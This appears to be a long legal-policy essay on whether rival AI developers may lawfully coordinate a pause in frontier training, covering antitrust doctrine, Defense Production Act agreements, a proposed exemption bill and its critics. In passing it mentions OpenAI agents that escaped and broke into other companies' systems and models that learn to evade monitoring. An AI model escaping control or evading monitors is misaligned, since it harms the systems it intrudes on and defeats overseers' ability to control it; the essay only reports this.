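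Even if the subscribers prove an agreement, they must show a loss to win damages. They would have to estimate how much better Claude or ChatGPT would have become without the agreement, and how much that improvement was worth to people who pay by the month and can cancel. If the slowdown first affects products in 2027, nobody who subscribed in September 2026 had lost anything when the complaint was filed. The injunction is more realistic, because federal law allows one against a threatened loss, but the subscribers would still have to show that the threat is real.

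Another suit by ChatGPT users shows that an antitrust claim over restricted AI output can fail early. The users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim, though Microsoft could not force the dispute into private arbitration. MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025) reported that, in what appears to be the same case, the two companies had called the theory "fact-free" and implausible. That dispute was about a supplier and its customer, not four competitors that had publicly agreed with one another, so the ruling is of little help in deciding whether *Buist* describes an agreement.

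If the judge allows *Buist* to proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' internal messages, the working group's agendas and plans for future training runs. Notes about test methods and security incidents would help the companies, but a message proposing a common date for the next large training run could help the plaintiffs more than everything the executives wrote on September 12.

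## Does the antitrust risk disappear if the government orders or encourages the halt?

A government order removes most of the antitrust risk, but encouragement removes very little. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so a court would ask who decided that the companies should stop. If Congress decided, Northgate and Calloway have not made an agreement. If the companies decided and an official merely praised them, their customers can still sue for treble damages. A third option is a procedure that lets competitors make agreements under close government supervision, which the Trump administration invoked for weapons makers in June 2026.

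### Obeying a binding order

Felstead considers it clear that companies obeying a legal mandate are not conspiring. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), in which landlords challenged a Californian city's rent limits as price fixing. The city had imposed the limits on all the landlords, who had not agreed on them with one another. If Congress banned large training runs, every developer could likewise stop on the same day without breaking section 1. The ban should also reduce the antitrust risk in Europe, because Article 101 requires an agreement too.

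The protection covers only what the government orders. Suppose a law bans runs above 10²⁶ operations for six months. If Northgate and Calloway also agree to hold back smaller runs, or to extend the halt to a seventh month, the law doesn't protect that part because it is their own agreement. A law requiring companies to settle the length of the halt among themselves would raise the same problem, unless Congress also exempted whatever they agreed to.

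If a court later found the order invalid, companies that had each obeyed it would still have made no agreement, though their customers might sue over broken contracts. The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that gives the president power over industry for national defense. Under its section 707, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody owes damages for an act or "failure to act" that results from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later strikes the order down. That protection would not cover an order under export law, such as the one Anthropic received in June.

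### When a state gives the order

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the state's legislature could try to act before Congress does. A state's order can also exempt conduct from federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California program that limited how many raisins growers could sell on the open market. The growers would probably have broken the law if they had agreed to the same limit privately. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit states from restraining competition.

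A state cannot exempt companies from antitrust law just by permitting them to restrain competition. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), wine producers set resale prices and filed them with the state, which made wholesalers charge those prices but never reviewed them. The Court said that such a scheme escapes antitrust law only if the state clearly expresses a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what the private companies do. California met only the first condition.

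A state halt would therefore be safest if the legislature set the terms itself. If it let developers decide when a pause should begin and end, state officials would have to review those decisions and be able to overrule them. A state board made up of the developers' own staff would need the same supervision. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a board run mostly by practicing dentists had told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that the board needed active supervision even though it was officially a state agency.

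The September letter from state lawmakers calling on the labs to agree on a pacing framework meets neither condition. A letter from legislators is not state policy, and nobody would supervise the framework. The letter would therefore give a developer that joined one no additional protection.

### When officials only approve

The leading case on informal federal approval is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the early 1930s, small refiners in the Midwest had more gasoline than they could store, and they sold the surplus so cheaply that prices fell across the market. The major oil companies agreed to buy the surplus. Each took responsibility for buying from one or more small refiners, known as its "dancing partners".

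The companies had some reason to think the government supported them. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 allowed industries to restrict competition under codes approved by the president. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, who administered the oil industry's code, had asked an industry committee to help end price wars. But the companies never got formal approval for their buying program, and they kept buying after May 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the part of the Act that authorized the codes.

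The same administration's Justice Department prosecuted them, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The Court said the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known about the program and "winked at" it, because Congress had specified how to get immunity and no other method would do.

An AI company that slowed down at the White House's request would be in a similar position. It could tell a jury about the request, and federal prosecutors might well decline to charge it for a while. But they generally have five years to bring criminal charges, so a later administration could prosecute an agreement that this one had encouraged. State attorneys general and customers could sue without waiting for a new administration. In the 1969 pollution case, too, the government had encouraged the carmakers to work together before it sued them over what they did.

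### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is one of the methods Congress has specified. It lets competitors cooperate for national defense under an agreement that the government has started, approved and supervised. Companies can suggest the idea, but they cannot begin the process themselves. It works like this:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. He can delegate the next steps to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official must normally consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and must get the attorney general's approval.
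2. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, again with the attorney general's approval.
3. The official or a delegate chairs meetings at which the companies work out the agreement. The attorney general and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates, and the chair keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must then find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement.
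5. The companies carry out the agreement, often through more detailed "plans of action". A federal employee attends their meetings. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it, and the attorney general or the official in charge can end it at any time.

A company that follows these steps has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under state law, which would address Felstead's worry that state attorneys general need not follow the federal government. The defense also covers the talks that produce the agreement. But the company can still be sued, and it must then prove that it kept to the agreement's terms and that the government actively supervised them. It loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law, and the defense doesn't cover anything it does after the government ends the agreement.

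The government used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump delegated the power in March 2020, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect nearly five months later, on August 17. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set up the agreement (Federal Register, 2021), and the attorney general made the required finding, recorded in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. The first plan of action covered protective equipment. FEMA discussed it with companies and the public at an online meeting in October, with an initial focus on making N95 masks (Justia, 2020). FEMA announced four more plans in May 2021, including one for test kits (Justia, *Federal Emergency Management Agency May 28, 2021*, 2021).

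The power is still in force. Most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but Congress exempted section 708 (Counsel Stack, *Termination of chapter*). The Energy Department issued rules in August 2025 for agreements with nuclear energy companies. On June 11, 2026, Trump made the necessary finding for munitions and delegated the power to the secretary of war (Federal Register, 2026).

Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the defense industry, said the agreements would let suppliers "work together, essentially collude" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, 2026). He wanted to bring all the makers of solid rocket motors into one room to discuss their investment and production plans. He had been pushing for this for nine months, and the president's finding was only the first step.

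### Could section 708 cover a stop?

The COVID-19 agreement, the nuclear rules and the munitions finding were all meant to increase supply. A coordinated pause would reduce it, at least for new models, and it is unclear whether section 708 allows that.

The wording of the statute gives the companies a reasonable argument that a pause could qualify. Until 2009, the stated purpose of these agreements was to develop preparedness programs and expand "productive capacity and supply". Congress then changed this to simply helping provide for the national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Pausing development of a model that could break into power grids and hospitals might count as such protection. This danger has some precedent, since OpenAI's escaped agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

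The counterargument is that Congress wrote the Act to make sure the country could get what it needed. The title of section 708 still refers to expanding "production capacity and supply", and the Energy Department's 2025 rules repeat much of the older wording (eCFR, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act*, 2025). A judge could conclude that Congress simplified the sentence in 2009 without meaning to authorize agreements to produce less. No court appears to have decided the point for a halt of this kind, and the companies might not learn whether their agreement gave them a defense until a customer sued them, by which time they would have stopped for months.

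The attorney general's finding would be another obstacle, because it would require an explanation of why the government could not achieve the same purpose through joint testing, more secure training environments or a pause limited to models that had failed a test. This requirement would favor a narrow agreement, such as Alaga and Schuett's scheme, over a six-month industry-wide halt. It might also improve the companies' case in court, because they could cite a published explanation of why nothing milder would work.

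Five to nine months is a long time to wait if capabilities are advancing quickly. The Act has a faster emergency route that lets the official approach companies without first consulting the attorney general and the FTC, though the attorney general would still have to make the final finding. But the president can use this route only after an event has damaged or destroyed critical infrastructure, and a pause would be meant to prevent such an event.

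A larger weakness is that these agreements are voluntary. Under the nuclear rules, a company can leave by giving written notice. If an AI agreement had the same rule, Calloway could sign, wait for Northgate to stop and then withdraw. The companies could try to add a notice period or a penalty for leaving early. The government would have to approve these terms, but courts would then be more willing to enforce them. Even so, no developer would have to sign the agreement.

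### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord that the five leading American developers and Nvidia signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. In it, they promised four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino describes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
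- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", mentions no consequences for a company that breaks its promises, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

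None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. If an auditor found a problem serious enough to make one company stop a training run, its rivals would not have to stop. At most, therefore, the accord assures Northgate that Calloway's worst mistakes are a little more likely to come to light.

Signing the accord probably doesn't protect anyone from an antitrust suit either, because the president's signature does not turn it into a statute and a ceremony with six executives does not follow the procedure in section 708. This hardly matters for most of the promises, since a company that hires an auditor or sets up a board committee is managing its own affairs, and rivals can usually discuss safety standards lawfully.

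The regular meetings are riskier, because they bring together the same companies that subscribers had sued eleven days earlier over an alleged slowdown. The accord gives the executives a legitimate reason to meet, so a court should not infer much from the meetings alone. But if the executives used a meeting to agree on a date for the next large training run, the president's endorsement would not protect them, just as Ickes's request did not protect the oil companies. The plaintiffs could also use the record of the meetings to show who had met whom.

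### Asking for a halt together

If the government has neither ordered nor encouraged a halt, competing developers can still ask it to act. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, protects joint efforts to persuade the government, even if the companies hope the resulting government action will harm their rivals.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of railroads had campaigned for laws restricting trucking. They disguised some of their publicity as the work of independent groups and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court found no violation of the Sherman Act. It applied the same principle in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), where a union and large coal companies had allegedly lobbied for a minimum wage that smaller mines could not afford.

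Northgate and Calloway could therefore write to Congress together, pay for a joint advertising campaign and help draft a bill that stopped them both. Their motives would not matter, so antitrust law would allow this even if Sacks is right that the leading labs want rules that entrench them. The doctrine doesn't protect sham petitioning, in which companies use the process to hurt a rival and have no real interest in the result.

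It also doesn't let them start the halt while they wait for an answer. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., jointly refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, even assuming that the old fees were too low and that raising them served the public. The lawyers' right to lobby together for higher fees did not protect their joint refusal to take cases.

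A joint pause meant to push Congress into passing a law would look very similar, as would one that the companies described as temporary until Congress acted. Each company could still stop on its own, and they could say in the same joint letter that they would obey a mandate. But if they used the meetings about the letter to agree on when each would stop, the doctrine would protect only the letter. A court may also allow evidence of lobbying to help explain the purpose of other conduct, so the companies would be wise to keep the two separate.

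### Two problems, one order

A company considering a joint halt worries that its rivals may cheat and its customers may sue. The two-firm example shows how the government's role affects both risks. Suppose the firms agree privately to stop, with only informal government encouragement, and each expects antitrust suits to cost it 1.2 on average. Stopping together is then worth 1.8 to each firm instead of 3, which is less than the 2 each would get if both raced. A section 708 agreement removes most of that legal cost but adds no penalty for racing. A binding order removes it too, and suppose it also adds an expected penalty of 1.5 for racing.

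| What the government does | Northgate's payoff if both stop | Racing while Calloway stops, prisoner's dilemma | Racing while Calloway stops, assurance problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages a private agreement | 1.8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Approves a section 708 agreement | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Orders both to stop | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

If the government only encourages a halt, Northgate does better by racing, whether the firms face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Under a section 708 agreement, it will stop in an assurance problem if it trusts Calloway enough, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order makes stopping the better choice in both. The penalty for violating the order does not depend on an agreement between rivals, unlike the penalties in a private contract, which a court would probably refuse to enforce.

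The order has to rest on legal authority. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. An agency that used an old statute to stop AI training nationwide would almost certainly face that objection. As the drilling moratorium showed, a judge can block such an order within a month. The companies would then be free to race again, and if they kept to the halt by mutual understanding, the order would no longer protect them from antitrust claims.

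The president might try another part of the Defense Production Act, which lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In 1950, the government used the Act to ban construction of new places of amusement, such as bowling alleys, to save building materials. That is a precedent for stopping private projects, but the ban's purpose was to secure supplies for defense. This part of the Act is also less durable than section 708. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* describes a temporary extension that ends no later than December 11, 2026.

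A statute written for the purpose would be much safer. It probably would not require the government to compensate every developer for a temporary stop. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months while planners studied how to protect the lake. The Supreme Court held that such a delay does not automatically entitle owners to payment. Developers could still claim compensation by arguing that their own losses were unusually severe.

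Politics is probably the greater obstacle. Felstead called a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Members of Congress who voted for a halt would have to answer for its economic effects without being able to prove that it had prevented anything. They would also have to decide whom to trust with the power to lift it. An official with that power could let some companies restart before others. Anthropic had already spent nineteen days in June under an order that did not apply to its rivals.

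## What would a safe harbor for a coordinated pause permit, and who opposes it?

Only Congress could reliably protect a coordinated pause from lawsuits by customers and states. The federal antitrust agencies can reassure companies that want to test one another's models or share warnings, but cannot stop others from suing. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let competitors agree to stop training. Opponents of an exemption include two Republican senators and the chairman of the FTC, who suspect that the leading AI companies want protection from competition.

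### Four kinds of protection

A safe harbor is a rule that protects conduct from some or all antitrust liability if the conduct meets stated conditions. Four legal instruments could provide one, or something close to it.

The weakest option is agency guidance, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explain how they expect to enforce the law. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and later asked the public to comment on a replacement. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute among the groups that urged the agencies to address AI. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August 2026, and several experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber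 of Commerce were still asking for it in November.

A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department answers in a business review letter, which states only its present intentions. Just Security argues that such letters often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. In March 2020, however, the antitrust agencies promised to answer urgent pandemic requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

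The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) offers more protection, because courts have to follow it. They must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture pay only actual damages if they lose. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Northgate and Calloway could use it for a joint testing laboratory but not for a pause.

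Finally, Congress can pass an exemption that makes certain conduct lawful, under state antitrust law as well as federal law if it chooses.

| Instrument | Does it stop private suits? | Does it stop state attorneys general? | Shared testing and information | An agreement to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | No | No | Can reassure companies | Cannot make it lawful |
| Business review letter | No | No | Can clear one plan with the Justice Department | Possible in theory, but a court could still condemn the plan |
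| NCRPA | No, but limits them to actual damages | No, but limits them to actual damages | Covers qualifying joint ventures | Excluded |
| Statutory exemption | Yes, if the companies meet its conditions | Yes, if it also covers state law | As Congress decides | As Congress decides |

Suppose a six-month pause costs each of a million subscribers $3 a month, and they prove it in court. Their losses total $18 million, so the companies would owe $54 million in treble damages. Guidance or a favorable letter would not reduce that. If Congress extended the NCRPA to pauses, the companies would owe $18 million, and under a full exemption they would owe nothing.

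Felstead proposes such an extension. Congress would allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This might help less than he hopes, because a court would then judge the pause under the rule of reason, and under the 1978 engineers' case it could still refuse to consider whether the pause made anyone safer. Congress would also have to tell judges to count safety as a benefit.

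### The cybersecurity exemption of 2015

Felstead's other legislative model is an exemption that Congress created for cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to warn competitors about cyberattacks because lawyers had told them that sharing information might break antitrust law. The agencies issued a statement that April to reassure them, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015.

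The Act lets companies share signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and help one another respond. It does not let them fix prices, divide markets, organize boycotts, or exchange customer lists or plans for future competition. Just Security acknowledges that the Act may not have changed the legal limits much, but argues that it made them far clearer.

A copy of this exemption for AI would let Northgate warn Calloway that its newest model had learned to evade monitoring. Calloway could then decide whether to stop work on a similar model, but the two could not agree to stop. Congress could accept the 2015 exemption fairly easily because companies that share warnings still compete just as hard. A pause works by making them compete less, so its supporters have to show that the extra safety is worth the lost competition.

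Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 Act already covers some AI safety research, but he would prefer that Congress add an explicit exemption for the risks of frontier models.

### A bill that would cover a pause

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes much further than the 2015 law. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on July 23. The U.S. House's version (2026) has nine sponsors, six of them Republicans. In a one-page summary, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) emphasized Chinese companies' distillation of American models, which American developers could resist better by working together.

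The bill covers many other dangers, including AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that its operators can no longer oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of either. Companies could share information about these risks and agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce them. That seems broad enough to permit a six-month halt on large training runs, a limit on recursive self-improvement, or Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

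Suppose Northgate and Calloway both find that their newest models evade monitoring. Under the bill, they could proceed as follows:

1. They send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the danger and the work they intend to stop.
2. They stop. They do not need the department's approval or have to wait for an answer.
3. If customers sue, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the danger. Other purposes may account for no more than an insubstantial part of what they did.
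4. If the companies fail to prove this, the attorney general can ask a court to end the pause. The attorney general can also do so by showing that the pause is likely to increase the covered dangers overall.

The same defense would work against most state antitrust claims, because the bill borrows the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws that are consistent with federal antitrust law. It might not work against claims under state consumer protection laws, such as the Massachusetts law in the U-Haul case. A defense also does not prevent a lawsuit, so the companies could spend years in court before a judge or jury accepted it.

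The exclusive-purpose test could cause trouble for the companies that most need an agreement. Northgate will stop only if Calloway does, because otherwise it would lose customers. A plaintiff could argue that Northgate therefore had a second purpose, protecting its market position. Northgate could reply that its market position explains why it needed an agreement, but that the agreement's purpose was safety. Northgate's argument seems better, though a jury might doubt it if the company's internal messages were mostly about market share.

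The attorney general's power to seek an injunction could matter even more. The covered dangers include China developing AI in a way that poses a significant threat to American national security. An administration that thought a pause was helping Chinese developers catch up could ask a court to end it, even if the companies were sincere.

The bill would also allow milder agreements. A company can slow distillation by first offering a new model only to trusted partners, but this achieves little if a competitor sells an equally capable model to everyone. Companies might also want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but a company that did so alone would lose time to its rivals. Just Security gives both examples and warns that antitrust law could hinder both kinds of agreement.

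Opponents could easily exploit the bill's weaknesses. It sets no time limit on a pause, does not require a government official to attend the companies' discussions, and has no rule about who may join. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret, so two developers could pause for a year without their customers or any state official learning of the agreement. The bill's ban on price fixing, market division and boycotts covers information sharing but not pauses. A price agreement disguised as a pause would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but someone would have to discover it first.

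Some senators tried to get an exemption through Congress faster by adding it to the annual defense policy bill, which passes almost every year and so often carries unrelated measures. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but no AI exemption appears to have become law.

### A waiver for conversations or for commitments?

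In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Agency guidance might be enough for these, since companies can already discuss test methods and accidents with fairly little legal risk. But the second step of Amodei's plan also includes limits on the speed of AI progress, and companies need something like the Schiff-Banks bill to promise one another that they will respect such limits.

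People in Washington seem to have understood the request in the broader sense, as asking for permission to stop and not only to talk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown might be illegal. The broader reading may explain some of the hostility that followed, since a person could reasonably support permission to talk but reject permission to stop.

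Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. He was right about outside evaluators and about OpenAI's own pauses, which need no agreement with anyone, but he would have been wrong about a promise to Anthropic to stop training on a certain date. The four customers who sued in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies went ahead with an agreement of that general kind.

### Does legal doubt deter useful cooperation?

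Supporters of an exemption argue that companies already avoid useful safety work because the law is unclear. The most detailed version of this argument appeared in Just Security. The contributors who wrote it are not neutral, because they had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the bill's sponsors.

Some of their evidence is weak. They report that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite company lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more, but outsiders cannot check this. They also quote the Institute for Law & AI, but its 2024 statement was only a forecast that cautious company lawyers would probably not allow much cooperation between ordinary employees of rival companies. The companies have complained about antitrust law for years, but a company that wants an exemption has a reason to exaggerate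 the obstacle.

Felstead sees another possible sign in the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. They tested only models that were already public, perhaps because they feared that regulators would object to their testing unreleased ones. But a company has many other reasons not to show a competitor its unreleased models.

Testimony by Chris Meserole is more persuasive. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing ways to detect distillation, and had kept them from talking at all about ways to stop it. He also said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12-18 months to 4-6 months. These companies lose money when someone copies their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to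 fight distillation together, and something must be stopping them if they are not even discussing how.

Antitrust law may not be what holds developers back from cooperating. Just Security accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Musk's SpaceXAI does not belong to the forum, and antitrust law does not explain why it would stay out when four close competitors have joined.

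The companies also cooperate more than the complaint suggests. The forum has organized several exchanges of information. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, although they had no exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. The companies' lawyers seem to allow a good deal of discussion, and perhaps stop their clients when they start to discuss joint action.

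The case law suggests that a binding coordinated pause is probably illegal, so "legal doubt" is arguably the wrong description, and a lawyer who forbids a pause is giving sound advice. Clear guidance could remove unfounded fears about joint testing, but accurate guidance about a pause would mostly confirm the legal fears. Meserole's evidence therefore supports new guidelines, or an exemption like the one from 2015. It does not show that Congress should legalize a pause, since Congress would first have to believe that a pause would do more good than harm.

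The agencies could test with little effort how much the law deters cooperation by publishing guidance that clearly permits companies to share evidence of distillation and test one another's unreleased models. If the companies started doing both within a few months, the law was probably the obstacle. If nothing changed, rivalry would be the more likely explanation, though companies might still fear private suits, which guidance doesn't prevent.

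### The case against an exemption

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to companies asking for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Speaking at Georgetown University on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay appeared, he said the regulations would create "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that anyone who also considered the exemption "should be deeply suspicious". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

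His argument has a sound economic basis. Competitors who agree to hold back usually risk losing neglected customers to a newcomer. If regulation keeps newcomers out, existing companies normally still compete with one another. A market with both an exemption and high barriers to entry could lose both protections, leaving customers with no alternative.

Godoy called these remarks the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the request. By October, according to Law360, the administration was calling it "moat-digging". Ferguson may be more open to guidance. In 2024, as a commissioner, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, which gave Felstead some hope that the FTC would write new ones.

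Two Republican senators were blunter on the same day as Ferguson's speech. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*, quotes Josh Hawley of Missouri as saying "There is no world in which I will consent" to exempting "a small group of three or four" of the most powerful companies in history so that they can collude. Hawley is right that the number of companies matters. When there are only a few, each can watch the others, which makes an agreement easier to keep, so either a pause or a price cartel might work among frontier developers.

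Ted Cruz of Texas accused AI executives of wanting to "lock in our monopoly status" and said that if they were about to destroy the world, "how about, don't. How about, stop." His call to stop resembles Sacks's dare and has the same weakness. His charge about monopoly is more serious, and he and Hawley are well placed to act on it because both sit on the Senate Judiciary Committee, which normally handles antitrust bills.

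Some critics of corporate power also oppose the exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in *Washington Monthly*, calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Companies could discuss test methods, accidents and security under existing law if each remained free to decide what to do about the results. Northgate would learn more about the danger from such talks, but because of that freedom it would still not know whether Calloway would stop.

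Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, was similarly skeptical about leaving safety to the companies. She responded to the White House accord by calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asking Congress to help regulate AI, ABC News reported in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also preferred regulation to an exemption, saying the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

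These critics are right that companies would not need an exemption to obey a law requiring a pause, but Congress has not passed one. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. If Congress neither requires a pause nor permits a coordinated one, a worried company can stop alone or agree with its rivals to stop and risk an antitrust case.

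Other experts in the survey trusted Congress less than the agencies. One feared that lawmakers would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, and preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. That flexibility is useful to the government, but a company that has stopped a billion-dollar training run could lose its protection halfway through the pause if the agencies withdrew their guidance.

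### Testing a narrower clause

A more careful statute might satisfy some of the opponents. Suppose Congress exempted an agreement between AI developers to stop specified work, on five conditions:

1. The companies publish the agreement before it takes effect, including what stops, what would end the pause early and who decides.
2. A federal official attends every meeting and keeps a record.
3. The companies do not discuss prices, customers or any product plans that the pause does not affect.
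4. The exemption ends after 90 days unless a federal agency publishes its reasons for renewing it.
5. Any developer may join on the same terms, and members may not punish one that declines.

The clause does the most to address Hawley's worry about collusion. An official would hear any discussion of prices in the meetings. Customers and state attorneys general could read the agreement, whereas the notice in the Schiff-Banks bill is secret. Executives could still call one another after the meeting, but the exemption would not cover what they said.

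A pause might keep prices higher for customers even if the companies never discussed prices. A company that expects no better model from its competitors for three months has less reason to cut the price of its own. No condition on the safe harbor can remove this effect, because the pause works by slowing competition. Congress would have to decide that the safety was worth the higher prices, and the Supreme Court left that kind of decision to Congress in the engineers' case.

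The time limit lowers the cost to subscribers. In the earlier example, a million subscribers would lose $9 million over 90 days instead of $18 million. The limit also reduces the risk of foreign developers pulling ahead. If Chinese developers are at least three months behind and keep their present pace, they cannot overtake the Americans during one 90-day term, though they might if the agency kept renewing it. The main drawback is that companies would know the end date and could spend the pause preparing enormous training runs for day 91. If the agreement allowed small experiments, they would also have better algorithms for those runs.

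Ferguson's objection depends on what else Congress does. This clause alone creates no barrier to entry. A start-up that declined to join could keep training and catch up while the leaders waited, so the leaders would face more competition. If Congress also passed expensive licensing rules, his objection would apply, and the right to join the pause would not resolve it, because a newcomer wants to compete with the leading companies and joining would prevent that.

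Khan's objection would remain even with an observer, because the companies would still choose what to stop, when to stop it and when to resume. They would probably choose terms that suited them. Congress could require an official to approve the terms, but that would bring back much of the delay in the Defense Production Act's procedure.

The exemption would also let courts enforce the agreement, an advantage its supporters rarely mention. Once Congress had made the pause lawful, Calloway could sue Northgate for breaking it. American courts enforce an agreed payment only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the companies could not set an arbitrarily high penalty to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-firm example, Northgate gains 1 by racing in secret while Calloway loses 2. If Northgate had to pay Calloway that 2, cheating would stop being worthwhile only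 once the chance of detection passed 50%. That is a demanding threshold, and a government fine of 5 would lower it to 20%. Embedded evaluators would make detection more likely, and the exemption should let them tell every member whether the others had stopped.

European law would still apply to the companies' business in Europe. The published terms might help the companies argue there that the pause was necessary and limited, but would also give the European Commission a complete description of the agreement.

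The hardest problem comes from the fifth condition, under which no developer has to join and members may not punish outsiders. This answers much of the fear of a cartel, but it also lets a single determined competitor undermine the pause. If four of the five leading American developers stopped for 90 days, the fifth could gain three months on all of them. The four would know this, and in a close race they might not sign.
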